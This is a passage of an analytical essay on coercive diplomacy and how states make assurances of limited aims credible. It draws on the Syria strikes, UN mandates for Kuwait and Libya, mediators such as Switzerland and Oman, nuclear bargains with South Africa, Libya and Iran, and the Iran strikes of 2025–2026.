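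In 2018 the week of public threats probably did more to alert the Syrian government than any call to the Russians. McKenzie accepted that people might have left the three sites beforehand but said much of the equipment could not be moved. The allies had chosen to strike before dawn partly to avoid killing many people. McKenzie also said Syria launched more than 40 air defense missiles, most of them after the last allied missile had landed. This suggests that Syrian crews did not know exactly when the attack would come, although they may have been unable to track the incoming missiles.

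Chemical attacks continued after the first strike, and Mattis concluded that Assad "did not get the message last year." The White House's *Background Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Syria* (2018) reports that Assad's forces used chlorine as many as three times between 29 April and 6 May 2017, within a month of the strike on Shayrat. According to the officials, they then used sarin on 18 November, chlorine on 22 January 2018, and later both at Douma. International inspectors later found evidence of chlorine at Douma but not of sarin.

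The notice is hard to blame for this failure. The same officials said that Assad used chemical weapons because he was short of soldiers and did not want to lose more storming rebel-held areas. Destroying a few more aircraft at Shayrat would not have relieved that shortage. The strike's small size and the effort to present it as an isolated event probably mattered more. Four days later, American commanders were calling it "a one-off strike," The Washington Times (2017) reported. That may have reassured Moscow, but it also gave Assad reason to think that he could survive the next strike, much as Obama's promise to keep ground troops out of Libya had reassured Gaddafi.

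Restraint probably reduced the military effect of the 2018 strike, but mainly through the choice of targets. The allies did not bomb other chemical weapons sites because doing so would have put more civilians at risk, and officials admitted that Assad still had sarin, chlorine and munitions to deliver them. Reports of chemical attacks became much rarer afterwards but did not stop. The United States later accused Syria of using chlorine in May 2019. The 2018 strike was heavier than the one in 2017 and may have deterred Assad, but he also had less use for the weapons because he had retaken the last rebel areas around Damascus by the end of spring 2018.

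### When the party warned is the target

Before both strikes, the United States warned a third party whose troops might have been hit. A warning to the target itself, such as the messages Washington sent to Tehran in June 2025, is harder to make credible and more dangerous to send early. Both sides may want to spare the workers at a weapons plant, but the target also wants to save the plant. If it hears in time, it can move equipment, ready its air defenses or fire first. Early notice is therefore least risky for the attacker when the target cannot move what the attacker wants to destroy and cannot easily defend it. The laboratories at Barzeh met both conditions, but stocks of sarin or flyable aircraft could have been moved.

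The target also has more reason to suspect a trick, because an attacker could name one site to draw defenders away from another. If the missiles then hit only the named site, the target has confirmed the limit on the attack's extent for that night. But it can confirm that the attack is over only by waiting, and the risk of waiting is what it was trying to judge. An attacker could keep its surprise by sending the message after its weapons had landed. The attacker would then give up nothing by sending the message, so the target would have little more reason to believe it than to believe a statement to the press.

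## Mandates, guarantors and go-betweens as vouchers for limited aims

An attacker whose assurances are doubted may look for someone else to back them. The UN Security Council can authorize force for a stated purpose, which gives other governments some information about the attacker's aims. A guarantor can promise to punish the attacker for going further, which gives the attacker more reason to keep its own promise. A go-between carries messages and may say whether he believes them, but he usually has no power to punish anyone who lies to him.

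### Why the Council's approval might be informative

The Security Council has fifteen members, and a resolution needs nine votes and no veto from the United States, Britain, France, Russia or China. Thompson (2006) argues in *Coercion Through IOs* that the Council's approval is informative because many of its members do not share the attacker's interests. Approval from a coalition of the willing is much less informative, since its members joined because they already agreed with the attacker. Approval from a regional organization falls somewhere in between.

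Seeking approval is also costly in ways that should deter a state with large ambitions. Thompson describes four overlapping costs:

- The state loses freedom of action, because it has to propose goals that others can accept.
- It must bargain for votes.
- It has to wait, which gives the enemy time to prepare.
- It then fights under closer scrutiny, some of it from governments that would be glad to catch it cheating.

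In Thompson's account, the signal is meant for countries that are not being attacked. Their leaders worry about what a powerful state will do next, and their citizens, who know little about the dispute, rely on the Council's verdict to judge it. In a January 2003 poll, two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons. Chapman (2009), in *Audience Beliefs and International Organization Legitimacy*, found that between 1946 and 2001 US presidents gained more approval at the start of a military dispute if the Council supported them, and that the gain was larger when the interests of its veto-holding members were further from American ones. This fits the idea that people learn more from an endorsement that was hard to get. In *Securing Approval*, Chapman argues that the public at home may also take a refusal as a sign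 that an action is too aggressive or will cost too much.

In *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force*, Voeten (2005) argues that governments turn to the Council for political reassurance about the consequences of a war, and doubts that they are seeking an impartial judgment. The Council's decisions mark a limit that other states can agree to defend against American power. If he is right, a mandate adds a penalty as well as information, because a state that exceeds it may face opposition from many governments at once.

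A target hoping to rely on any of this faces two difficulties. First, a leader with hidden aims may also go to the Council. In the mathematical model of *The Informational Role of International Institutions and Domestic Politics*, domestic politics can force leaders with private agendas to behave like leaders without them. That may restrain such a leader for a time, but it also makes a request for approval weak evidence of his aims. Second, Thompson concedes that international organizations typically cannot solve the commitment problems of powerful states, citing the American decision to abandon the UN before invading Iraq in 2003. Commitment problems usually matter more to the target of an attack than to third parties.

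### Kuwait in 1991

Thompson's main evidence is the war over Kuwait, which Iraq invaded on 2 August 1990. The Council imposed a trade embargo four days later. American and British warships were ready to enforce it but let ships through until 25 August, when a further resolution allowed them to use force. The United States had wanted permission for "minimum use of force," which it could have interpreted almost as it liked, but China, France and the Soviet Union insisted on narrower language. The Soviets later asked for a deadline of 31 January 1991 for Iraq's withdrawal, the Americans wanted an earlier one, and they settled on 15 January. President George H. W. Bush worried that the Iraqi army was using the time to dig in and that American soldiers would die as a result.

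The delay gained Bush support from governments that had been suspicious of American intentions. King Fahd of Saudi Arabia had at first strongly resisted American help, and a Soviet official complained that nobody could guarantee the Americans would leave Saudi Arabia afterwards. By November, every European and Arab member of the emerging coalition except Britain had made Security Council approval a condition of supporting an offensive. About forty countries eventually contributed. This is good evidence that approval mattered to them, but it is less clear that it changed their view of American aims. Some leaders may have already trusted Washington and needed the UN's endorsement to satisfy their own citizens, which is the other half of Thompson's argument.

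Resolution 678, adopted on 29 November 1990, authorized "all necessary means" to get Iraq out of Kuwait. The coalition drove Iraq out and stopped on 28 February 1991, with Saddam Hussein still in power. Bush later wrote that occupying Iraq would have gone "way beyond" what the resolutions allowed. His son and General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed that he had felt bound by them. But he also feared a costly occupation and a power vacuum in the region, and his Arab partners did not want a foreign army to overthrow Saddam. These concerns might have led him to stop even without the resolutions.

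The war stayed limited in 1991 because the coalition's members shared an understanding of what they had agreed to and Bush wanted to keep their support. The wording of the mandate would not have stopped a president who wanted to go on. Resolution 678 also authorized states to restore "international peace and security in the area," and in 2003 the American and British governments cited it in their legal case for invading Iraq.

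None of this seems to have reassured Saddam, who already expected the siege of Iraq to outlast a withdrawal from Kuwait. On 15 February 1991, Bush gave him another reason to doubt by publicly urging Iraq's army and people to force him from power. The Soviet official also had a point about Saudi Arabia, because American forces stayed there until 2003. The mandate covered the war with Iraq and did not limit American bases elsewhere.

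### Libya in 2011

In March 2011, Muammar Gaddafi's army was advancing on Benghazi, the main city held by Libyan rebels. On 17 March, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, ruled out a foreign occupation force and demanded a ceasefire. American, British and French forces began attacking two days later, and NATO soon took command.

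President Obama told Americans on 28 March that broadening the military mission to include regime change "would be a mistake." He gave the practical reason that the coalition would splinter if it tried to overthrow Gaddafi by force. But he also said that Libya would be better off without Gaddafi and that he would pursue that goal by non-military means. On 15 April he published an article with British prime minister David Cameron and French president Nicolas Sarkozy. They wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power and that NATO had to continue its operations for as long as he stayed.

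The three leaders' assurance could not have given Gaddafi much comfort. They still said that the bombing was not aimed at removing him from power, but they had tied its end to his departure. If he believed them, he could stop the attack only by giving up power.

NATO aircraft bombed command centers in Tripoli, France dropped weapons to rebels in the western mountains, and Qatar sent arms and soldiers. The rebels took Tripoli in August. On 20 October, NATO aircraft hit a convoy carrying Gaddafi as he fled Sirte, and rebel fighters caught and killed him.

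Critics say that the intervening states turned a mandate to protect civilians into one to change the government. South Africa had voted for the resolution, but its president, Jacob Zuma, complained in June that NATO was abusing it. According to Zuma, Gaddafi had accepted an African Union plan in April that included a ceasefire. The rebels rejected it because it did not require him to leave, and NATO did not press them to reconsider. NATO was still bombing in the autumn, when the rebels were besieging Sirte and Gaddafi's forces could not threaten Benghazi. In 2016 the Foreign Affairs Committee of Britain's House of Commons concluded that a limited intervention had drifted into a policy of regime change.

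Defenders answer that the Council had authorized all necessary measures and excluded only an occupation. Gaddafi's forces kept shelling the city of Misrata for months, and he never carried out the ceasefire that the resolution demanded. On this view, civilians would not have been safe until he lost the ability to order attacks on them. The governments that abstained knew what the text said, and Russia or China could have vetoed it. In December 2011 the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, said that NATO had stayed strictly within the mandate.

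Resolution 1973 did not say when the protection of civilians would be complete, so defenders of NATO's Libya campaign have the better argument about its text. Critics are more convincing about its purpose, because by summer 2011 NATO would not accept an outcome in which civilians were safe and Gaddafi remained in power. The resolution's ban on occupation was a more reliable assurance than its stated purpose. Small numbers of foreign soldiers helped the rebels, but no foreign army occupied the country. Outsiders could see whether the ban was kept, as they could with Nixon's promise about Cambodia.

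### Whether Libya decided the votes on Syria

On 4 October 2011, Russia and China vetoed a UN Security Council resolution condemning the Syrian government's violence against protesters. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told the Council that it could not consider Syria separately from the Libyan experience. Brazil, India and South Africa, all of which had complained about the Libyan campaign, abstained. Robert Gates, the American defense secretary until that July, later wrote that the Russians believed they had been deceived over Libya.

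Russia had reasons to protect Syria regardless of what happened in Libya. It sold weapons to Assad's government and kept a naval facility at the Syrian port of Tartus. Russia and China had also vetoed resolutions on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, so they were willing to block criticism of a government's conduct at home even without a betrayal. In February 2012 they vetoed another draft on Syria, although this one stated that it did not authorize military action. India and South Africa voted for it. This suggests that fear of another Libya mattered a good deal to the governments that changed their votes and somewhat less to Russia. China is harder to judge because it had less at stake in Syria.

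The two powers still sometimes authorized force. In December 2012 both voted for an African-led military mission to Mali, though Mali's authorities had asked for help.

If Libya did make later mandates harder to get, the intervening states suffered a penalty for overreaching. Like the loss of a good reputation, this penalty has the weakness of coming after the fact. Western governments first faced it in votes on Syria in October 2011, when Gaddafi had already lost Tripoli.

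### Guarantors, and who could restrain a great power

The Council had no means of stopping NATO once the bombing had begun. A guarantor is supposed to have such means. The best-known evidence that guarantors make promises believable comes from civil wars. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, studied 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990. Only 20 percent ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55 percent of wars between states. The fighters were often willing to compromise. They opened formal talks in 17 of the 41 wars, and in nearly all of those they drafted at least a ceasefire. Walter's later article, *Designing Transitions from Civil War*, reports that the two sides signed and carried out a settlement in eight of the 17.

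Walter explains the failures as a commitment problem. Peace in a civil war means merging two armies into one, so at some point each side has to disarm while the other could still attack. A group may refuse even a disarmament plan that is 95 percent safe if it would be wiped out in the other 5 percent. Negotiations always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed when none did. In Sudan, for example, the Anya Nya rebels delayed signing a peace agreement until Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia had personally guaranteed their safety.

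The finding rests on only 17 negotiations, and outside powers may prefer to guarantee settlements that already look likely to last. Walter also accepts that a guarantee cannot end a war the fighters would rather continue. Still, her explanation fits what the fighters did, and *Committing to Peace*, her book on wars up to 1992, again finds that these wars rarely ended in settlements without active outside help.

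Walter argues that a credible guarantor must have its own interest in keeping the promise, enough force to punish whichever side breaks it, and some way to show its resolve, such as troops on the spot. Ethiopia was much stronger than Sudan, and Britain was much stronger than either side in Zimbabwe. No country is much stronger than the United States. A small neutral state could sincerely promise to punish an American president for resuming an attack, but it could not do so.

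The target of a limited strike may need a guarantor less than a rebel army does. Walter points out that states keep their own forces after making peace, so they can often survive being cheated. This applies to a government that has lost one weapons plant but still has its missiles, though less so if the attacker also wants the missiles. A government that gives up its most dangerous weapons, as Gaddafi did under the 2003 deal, moves closer to the position of rebels who have disarmed.

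A guarantor can be weaker than the attacker if it can inflict enough loss to deter the attacker from going further. In the earlier example, an attacker could gain 80 by resuming its campaign but would lose a reputation worth 45. A guarantor who could impose a further loss of 50 would deter it only if the attacker thought the chance of punishment was above 70 percent. When a great power gives the assurance, the obvious guarantor is another great power. To end the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy offered a pledge not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles under UN supervision. Fidel Castro refused to admit inspectors, so the pledge never became formal, but the Nixon administration confirmed the understanding to Moscow in 1970. The United States did not invade Cuba while the Soviet Union existed. Moscow could have answered an invasion by putting pressure on West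 Berlin, and it kept troops in Cuba who would have been in the invaders' way. But Moscow did not prevent lesser attacks, and the CIA went on plotting against Castro for several years.

Such protection depends on whether the patron will take risks for its client. Russia had soldiers in Syria in 2017 and 2018 but did nothing to punish the United States for striking Assad's forces. It might have reacted differently to an attempt to overthrow him, which would have threatened its own position in Syria.

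An attacker's partners can also act as weak guarantors, since they can refuse it bases, money or overflight rights. Obama's remark that the coalition would splinter suggests that he took this constraint seriously in March 2011. By the summer, France and Britain wanted Gaddafi gone as much as he did, so the threat that they would leave had little force. Pauly treats partners mainly as possible spoilers of a coercer's promise, and in Libya, Qatar and France fit that description better than that of guarantor.

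### What a go-between can vouch for

Switzerland has represented American interests in Tehran since 1980, when the United States broke off relations with Iran. Its diplomats can deliver a message quickly, confirm who sent it and report how the recipient reacted, but they have no power to make either government keep its word.

Switzerland carried messages between the United States and Iran in January 2020. On 3 January an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the commander of Iran's foreign operations, in Baghdad. Within hours the United States had sent the Swiss embassy an encrypted message, reportedly warning Iran not to escalate, which the ambassador delivered by hand to Iran's foreign minister. Early on 8 January, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It then publicly declared its response over, and reportedly sent the same message through the Swiss.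 Iran was now the attacker giving an assurance of limited aims, and the United States did not strike back.

The Swiss channel was faster and more reliable than the one through Panikkar in 1950, which had distorted the message. But the Swiss could vouch only that the message was genuine. Trump's evidence that the assurance was true came from the bases, where the missiles had stopped and had killed no Americans, though more than 100 soldiers suffered brain injuries.

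The exchange also could not calm everyone who needed calming. A few hours after the attack, an Iranian air defense crew expecting American missiles shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

A go-between who adds his own opinion may be less useful than one who only delivers the text. Iran's 2003 offer, which Washington left unanswered, came through the Swiss ambassador in Tehran, Tim Guldimann, with a covering note on how far Iran's leaders had approved it. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, later said that officials could not tell which parts came from the Iranians and which from the ambassador. The doubt was reasonable, though it may have been partly an excuse, since many in the administration did not want to negotiate anyway. As Andrew Kydd explained in a 2003 article on mediation, a mediator who wants above all to prevent a war has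 reason to urge restraint whether or not his advice is sound, so the listener should discount it. Kydd concluded that a government will believe such advice only from a mediator who is on its side. A target could therefore learn more when a friend, rather than a neutral, says that the attacker means to stop.

Oman was friendly with both Washington and Tehran, and it showed that its contacts were real by helping to secure the release, in 2010 and 2011, of three American hikers whom Iran had imprisoned. American officials took this partly as a test of whether the Omanis could reach decision-makers in Tehran. In July 2012 American and Iranian officials met secretly in Muscat, the Omani capital, and further meetings there prepared the interim nuclear agreement of November 2013. Qatar and Pakistan also acted as go-betweens for the two governments in 2026.

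The Omanis could tell each side that the other's envoys could speak for its leaders, but they could not know how long those leaders or their policies would last. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) cites Beardsley's earlier finding that mediation tends to reduce conflict in the short run but that mediated settlements tend to be more fragile later. The full nuclear agreement that grew out of the Muscat talks took effect in January 2016. Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018, while international inspectors were reporting that Iran had kept to its terms.

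## Pairing threats with inducements to end a weapons program

The nuclear agreement that Trump left in 2018 combined a threat with an offer. Iran faced tighter sanctions, and possibly bombing, if it refused limits on its program, but it could sell its oil freely again if it accepted them. Governments usually make such offers to raise the value of compliance. The target may also learn something from an offer about what the coercer wants.

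### What an offer can reveal

A government that plans to destroy another has little reason to pay for a bargain with it, so an offer of payment is some evidence of limited aims. The strength of this evidence depends on when the payment comes and what the target can do with it. If a coercer promises trade concessions that will cost it 10 a year, it expects to give up 100 if it means to keep the bargain for ten years, but 10 at most if it plans to attack next spring. The promise should therefore do little to reassure the target, because it costs less to a coercer that plans to attack. Releasing frozen money at once is more convincing, because the target could spend it on air defenses, and a coercer that planned to attack would then have to fight a stronger opponent.

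Trade and diplomatic recognition are positive inducements because they give the target something. A negative assurance promises only that the coercer will refrain from something, such as attacking or trying to change the target's government. Many writers treat sanctions relief as an inducement, but Pauly objects that lifting sanctions merely ends a punishment, which would make a promise to lift them a coercive assurance.

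A target may welcome an inducement but still want a security assurance. In June 2006 the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China offered Iran a package of incentives and suggested that it might eventually be able to keep a uranium enrichment plant. But the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, said that "security assurances are not on the table," and Iran did not accept. This is weak evidence that the lack of assurances caused the refusal, because sanctions were not yet hurting Iran much and it could easily say no.

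### What makes the combination work

In *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), the political scientists Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock set three conditions for successful coercive diplomacy. Proportionality means the coercer's methods must be adequate to its aims, which is easier if it wants a change of policy rather than of government. Reciprocity means both sides understand which benefit will follow which concession, so that the target neither collects its reward too early nor waits for it indefinitely. Coercive credibility means the target expects to suffer if it refuses. They add that some members of the target state's elite may press the ruler to accept a deal while others shield him from outside pressure.

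Pauly's three remedies address a different question, whether the target believes that compliance will end its punishment. First, the coercer can attach a separate punishment to each demand, so that a target that meets one demand earns some relief even if it refuses the rest. Second, it can restrain allies or legislators who might punish the target on their own, or keep them out of the talks until there is a deal. Third, it can show the target what the coercer already knows, so that the target has less to fear from confessing.

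These steps can also reveal the coercer's intentions, because a government looking for an excuse to attack would welcome unmet demands and belligerent allies and have little reason to make the political effort to remove them.

### South Africa: one set of sanctions for two demands

From 1975 the United States pressed South Africa to sign the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Many governments were also demanding that South Africa end apartheid, its system of racial rule by the white minority. In August 1977, after Soviet satellites spotted a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, the United States threatened serious consequences and offered to show the South Africans its photographs. President Carter did not insist on a confession, and wrote on a memo, "Let them save face." South Africa canceled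 its planned test and denied that it wanted a bomb, but it later built six nuclear weapons.

Pauly argues that South Africa's leaders saw no point in signing the treaty because other countries would go on punishing them for apartheid. Andre Buys, who later chaired a working group on the country's nuclear strategy, said, "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." In 1986 Congress overrode President Reagan's veto of a sanctions bill that included a ban on nuclear trade among its measures against apartheid. The same year, an American envoy told South Africa's foreign minister, Pik Botha, that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform.

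A meeting in May 1981 fits this explanation less well. Reagan told Botha that he would not push for majority rule, which came close to separating the two demands. Botha still refused to sign, because he thought speculation about a South African bomb was a valuable deterrent. The meeting is an imperfect test of the explanation, since Reagan had also eased the pressure over the nuclear program and could not speak for Congress. But South Africa had no powerful ally and was fighting near Cuban troops in Angola, and it might have kept its weapons however Washington had arranged the sanctions. Congress also had good reason to oppose separating the demands, because doing so would have rewarded a government that was still enforcing apartheid.

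F. W. de Klerk, who became president in September 1989, gave in on both issues. Pauly accepts that other factors mattered more. The Cubans were leaving Angola, and white leaders did not want a Black-majority government to inherit the bombs. South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991, and President George H. W. Bush lifted the 1986 sanctions on the same day.

De Klerk's government hid the weapons program even while dismantling it. Officials feared that if they admitted building bombs, the world would treat South Africa as a second Iraq. They melted down the weapons' uranium before inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) arrived. The inspectors checked that none of it was missing but did not ask what it had been for. De Klerk revealed the arsenal only in March 1993. This is good evidence that a government can be ready to give up its weapons but still afraid to admit having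 had them.

### Libya: separate demands and secret talks

In the 1990s Libya had two major disputes with the United States, one about its pursuit of nuclear and chemical weapons and the other about the December 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people. In August 1998 the United States and Britain offered to end UN sanctions if Libya surrendered two suspects for trial. American sanctions would stay in place until Libya gave up its weapons programs. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, the UN suspended its sanctions, and secret talks began the next month.

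Settling the trial also made it politically possible for Washington to stop seeking Gaddafi's removal, which helped meet Jentleson and Whytock's condition of proportionality. But Gaddafi was not yet ready to disarm. In late 2001 or early 2002, his government paid at least $100 million for a uranium enrichment plant from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology on the black market.

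In March 2003 Gaddafi's son Seif al-Islam told British intelligence that Libya wanted to discuss its weapons. The Libyans asked for a non-aggression pact, but the Americans and British would guarantee nothing until the weapons were gone. The Libyans asked to meet someone who could speak for the British government and was not an intelligence officer, and Prime Minister Tony Blair sent a senior diplomat. In October Gaddafi asked the CIA's chief negotiator, Stephen Kappes, whether the United States would keep its promises. Kappes told him that President George W. Bush was a man of his word.

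Bush hid the talks from most of his administration, including John Bolton, a senior State Department official who opposed concessions to Libya. Israel did not know about them either. Before the first meeting, in a Geneva hotel, a British negotiator diverted the Libyans to another floor because Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, had walked into the breakfast room.

That October, American and British officials stopped the *BBC China*, a ship carrying equipment for Libya's enrichment program. Bolton, who did not know about the talks, planned to announce the seizure at a press conference. The negotiators instead kept it secret and took their evidence to Tripoli. Seif al-Islam later said that this secrecy had convinced his father that the Americans and British were not looking for a pretext to attack. The inference was reasonable, since a government preparing for war would have wanted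 the publicity.

In November Kappes gave the Libyans a recording of Khan discussing enrichment with the head of their program. When a team of experts visited in December, the Libyans admitted that they had wanted nuclear weapons and handed over warhead designs. Pauly treats the shared intelligence as an assurance, but it was also a threat. Kappes remarked that in other circumstances Colin Powell, the secretary of state, might have talked about the intelligence at the UN. The Libyans may have confessed because they could no longer plausibly deny the program, whether or not they felt safer.

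Vice President Dick Cheney credited force, and often pointed out that Libya announced its disarmament five days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein. But the Libyans had already revealed their most secret work by then, and the capture made Gaddafi hesitate. He suggested delaying the announcement, and Blair reassured him in a half-hour phone call before Libya went ahead on 19 December.

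The invasion of Iraq is a more serious rival explanation than Saddam's capture. Seif al-Islam approached the British shortly before it began, when American troops were already gathering in the region, so fear may well have prompted him. However, Libya was still importing equipment half a year after Baghdad fell. Most likely, the threat gave Gaddafi a stronger reason to seek a deal, and the assurances helped him to accept one. Sanctions also mattered. Libya was producing half as much oil as it had at its peak, and Jentleson and Whytock emphasize the role of Libyan officials who wanted to reopen the economy. These explanations are uncertain because outsiders know Gaddafi's thinking largely through his son and the officials who negotiated with him.

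By September 2004, Libya had shipped out the equipment it bought from Khan. The United States restored full diplomatic relations with Libya in 2006, and Britain signed a letter that year in which it and Libya promised not to use force against each other. When the United States and Britain went to war against Gaddafi in 2011, he no longer had a nuclear program to bargain with.

### Iran: dividing the sanctions

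In the agreement of July 2015, Iran gave up less than Libya had. It promised to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges for enriching uranium, send nearly all its enriched uranium abroad, and admit inspectors. In return, the other governments would lift their sanctions over its nuclear program. The negotiators left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups in the region.

Sanctions had been piling up since 1979, often with several purposes at once, so the negotiators had to decide which ones counted as nuclear.

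| Sanctions | Why they were hard to separate | What the negotiators agreed |
|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions | The same resolutions punished nuclear work and missile development | A new resolution replaced the old ones but kept restrictions on missiles |
| Measures against Iran's central bank | Washington had officially accused the bank of money laundering, though its real concern was the nuclear program | The accusation stood, but the bank regained its foreign assets and its access to the international payments system |
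| Sanctions written into American law | Only Congress could repeal them | The president suspended them with waivers that he had to keep renewing |

Iranian negotiators still feared that Washington would reimpose the same sanctions under another name, so the text made that a violation. They also obtained lists of the companies and people who would benefit.

Congress was the most obvious spoiler. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that a future president could revoke the agreement with "the stroke of a pen." The Obama administration then negotiated the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act with Congress, which gave members until 17 September to disapprove the agreement. Obama could veto a disapproval, so opponents would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. The law passed 98–1 in the Senate and 400–25 in the House, two months before the negotiators finished,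 so Iran could see in advance that Congress probably could not block the initial sanctions relief.

Israel might also have ruined the bargain by bombing Iran, and its leaders debated doing so from 2010 to 2012. The Obama administration refused to give Israel the tanker aircraft and heavy bombs it wanted, but shared American plans for a strike. It also sent so many senior officials to Israel that there was rarely a convenient moment to attack. Serious negotiations with Iran began after the Israeli debate had subsided. Pauly considers this timing hard to explain if Iran was responding only to threats. But the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, and the United States was making its threat to strike more explicit, so other pressure on Iran was rising as the danger of an Israeli attack fell.

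The negotiators did not make Iran admit to its past weapons research, much of which the IAEA had described in 2011. Jake Sullivan, one of the American negotiators, recalled that "we knew, and they knew that we knew." Israeli agents later stole some of Iran's nuclear records, which largely matched the IAEA's account but also showed that Iran had obtained more foreign warhead designs than inspectors had realized. A coercer that does not require a confession therefore risks missing part of the target's past weapons work.

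### The American withdrawal in 2018

When Trump withdrew, he restored the sanctions, including penalties on foreign companies that did business with Iran. His secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, issued twelve demands that covered Iran's nuclear program, missiles and regional allies, issues the agreement had kept separate. Iran kept to the nuclear limits for about a year and then began to exceed them.

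The withdrawal exposed a weakness in how Obama had managed Congress. He used waivers to avoid a treaty vote that he would have lost, but this meant his successor could restore the sanctions without a vote. The Iranians had asked what would happen if a Republican became president, and American negotiators replied that agreements tended to last and that other countries would criticize a government that broke one. Colin Kahl, an adviser to the vice president, thought Iran expected Europe and the UN to restrain Washington. European governments stayed in the agreement, but many European companies left Iran because they could not risk losing access to the American market.

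Pauly thinks that a target considering a deal worries more about being punished right after it complies than about the coercer changing its mind years later. Iran's decision in 2015 supports him, since its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, publicly predicted American bad faith and his government accepted the deal anyway. Iran also limited what it would lose if the United States broke the deal by keeping its scientists and storing its surplus centrifuges. A target can accept a less reliable promise when it can reverse its concessions.

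Events after 2018 also help test whether sanctions alone had produced the agreement. Sanctions mattered. Iran's economy shrank by 9 percent between 2012 and 2014, and Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in 2013 after blaming the country's problems on mismanagement of the nuclear dispute. But the sanctions that returned in 2018 were about as painful, and Iran did not make similar concessions. *When Do Threats Work?* argues more generally that targets tend to give way after assurances, rather than threats, become more credible.

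The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because Washington was now demanding much more of Iran, which had just seen it abandon a deal. The Obama administration had also softened its own demands in 2013 by offering to consider limited uranium enrichment in Iran. That offer probably helped, although a hint of a similar one in 2006 had not been enough.

### Whether inducements reward proliferation

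Critics of such bargains object, with some justification, that rewarding one country for ending its nuclear weapons program encourages others to start one. Tristan Volpe, whose work Pauly cites, explains how a state can use a partly developed program to extract concessions. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two power reactors if it froze its plutonium program. North Korea took the oil but secretly looked for ways to enrich uranium, and the deal collapsed before the reactors were complete.

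The objection is stronger against some inducements than others. If sanctions cost a country 10 a year for ten years and it then receives a payment of 20 for disarming, it is still 80 worse off than if it had never started a weapons program. If it receives only sanctions relief, it is 100 worse off, so Libya's experience gave other governments little reason to copy it. Iran gained more, because the agreement allowed it to enrich uranium, which the Security Council had earlier ordered it to stop doing temporarily. Other governments could reasonably conclude that Iran had won that concession by persisting. Defenders of the agreement could answer that Iran already knew how to enrich uranium and that no inducement would have removed that knowledge.

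Withholding relief from a government that has disarmed also gives others less reason to disarm, as the sanctions that outlasted Iraq's forbidden weapons did. Bush and Blair welcomed Gaddafi's announcement partly to show other governments that disarming would be rewarded. In March 2011, days after the bombing of Libya began, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the bargain had been a trick to disarm the country before attacking it. Although North Korea had already tested two nuclear devices and was looking for reasons to keep its weapons, the bombing gave it a good one.

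## Iran, 2025 and 2026: stated aims and what became of them

Unlike Gaddafi in 2011, Iran's leaders still had a large nuclear program when foreign aircraft began bombing. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on the night of 21–22 June. American officials told Tehran, publicly and privately, that they wanted only to destroy its nuclear facilities. Eight months later the United States and Israel attacked again, and President Trump invited Iranians to take over their government.

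### What the attackers said in June 2025

Both governments had serious reasons to give for the first attack. Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, far more than power reactors need, and on 12 June the IAEA's board had declared it in breach of its obligations. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House offers shifting rationales for war with Iran*, the US Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated that Iran needed "probably less than one week" to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a first device, though building a weapon would take months. Iran denied wanting a nuclear weapon. Vice President JD Vance said Trump had acted after concluding that the Iranians were not negotiating in good faith. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, replied that the United States had blown up diplomacy in the same week that Iran was meeting European governments, according to AFP's *Pentagon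 says U.S. strikes ‘devastated’ Iran’s nuclear program* (2025).

The table lists what Israeli and American leaders said about their aims. Most of the American statements appear in Axios' *Trump administration says U.S. does not seek regime change in Iran* and Boak and Pesoli's (2025) *Trump is open to regime change in Iran*.

| Date in June 2025 | Speaker | What he said about aims |
|---|---|---|
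| 13 | Benjamin Netanyahu, Israeli prime minister | Israel would attack for as long as it took to remove a threat to its survival. He told Iranians that this would also clear their path to freedom |
| 15 | Netanyahu | The fall of the regime could be a result of the war |
| 19 | Israel Katz, Israeli defense minister | Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, could not go on existing |
| 19 | Netanyahu | Changing the regime was up to Iranians and was not a formal Israeli goal |
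| 21 | Trump | The goal was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. Iran could have peace or a far greater tragedy |
| 21 or 22 | The US government, in a private message | These strikes were all it planned, and it was not planning regime change |
| 22 | Pete Hegseth, US defense secretary | The mission was not about regime change, and its scope was "intentionally limited" |
| 22 | Vance | The United States was at war with Iran's nuclear program, not with Iran |
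| 22 | Marco Rubio, US secretary of state | No operations were planned "right now" unless Iran attacked. Retaliation or a rush to build a bomb would "put the regime at risk" |
| 22, later that day | Trump | If the regime could not "MAKE IRAN GREAT AGAIN," why would there not be a regime change? |
| 23 | Katz | Israel was attacking the regime's instruments of repression in Tehran |
| 24 | Trump | He did not want regime change, because it would bring chaos |

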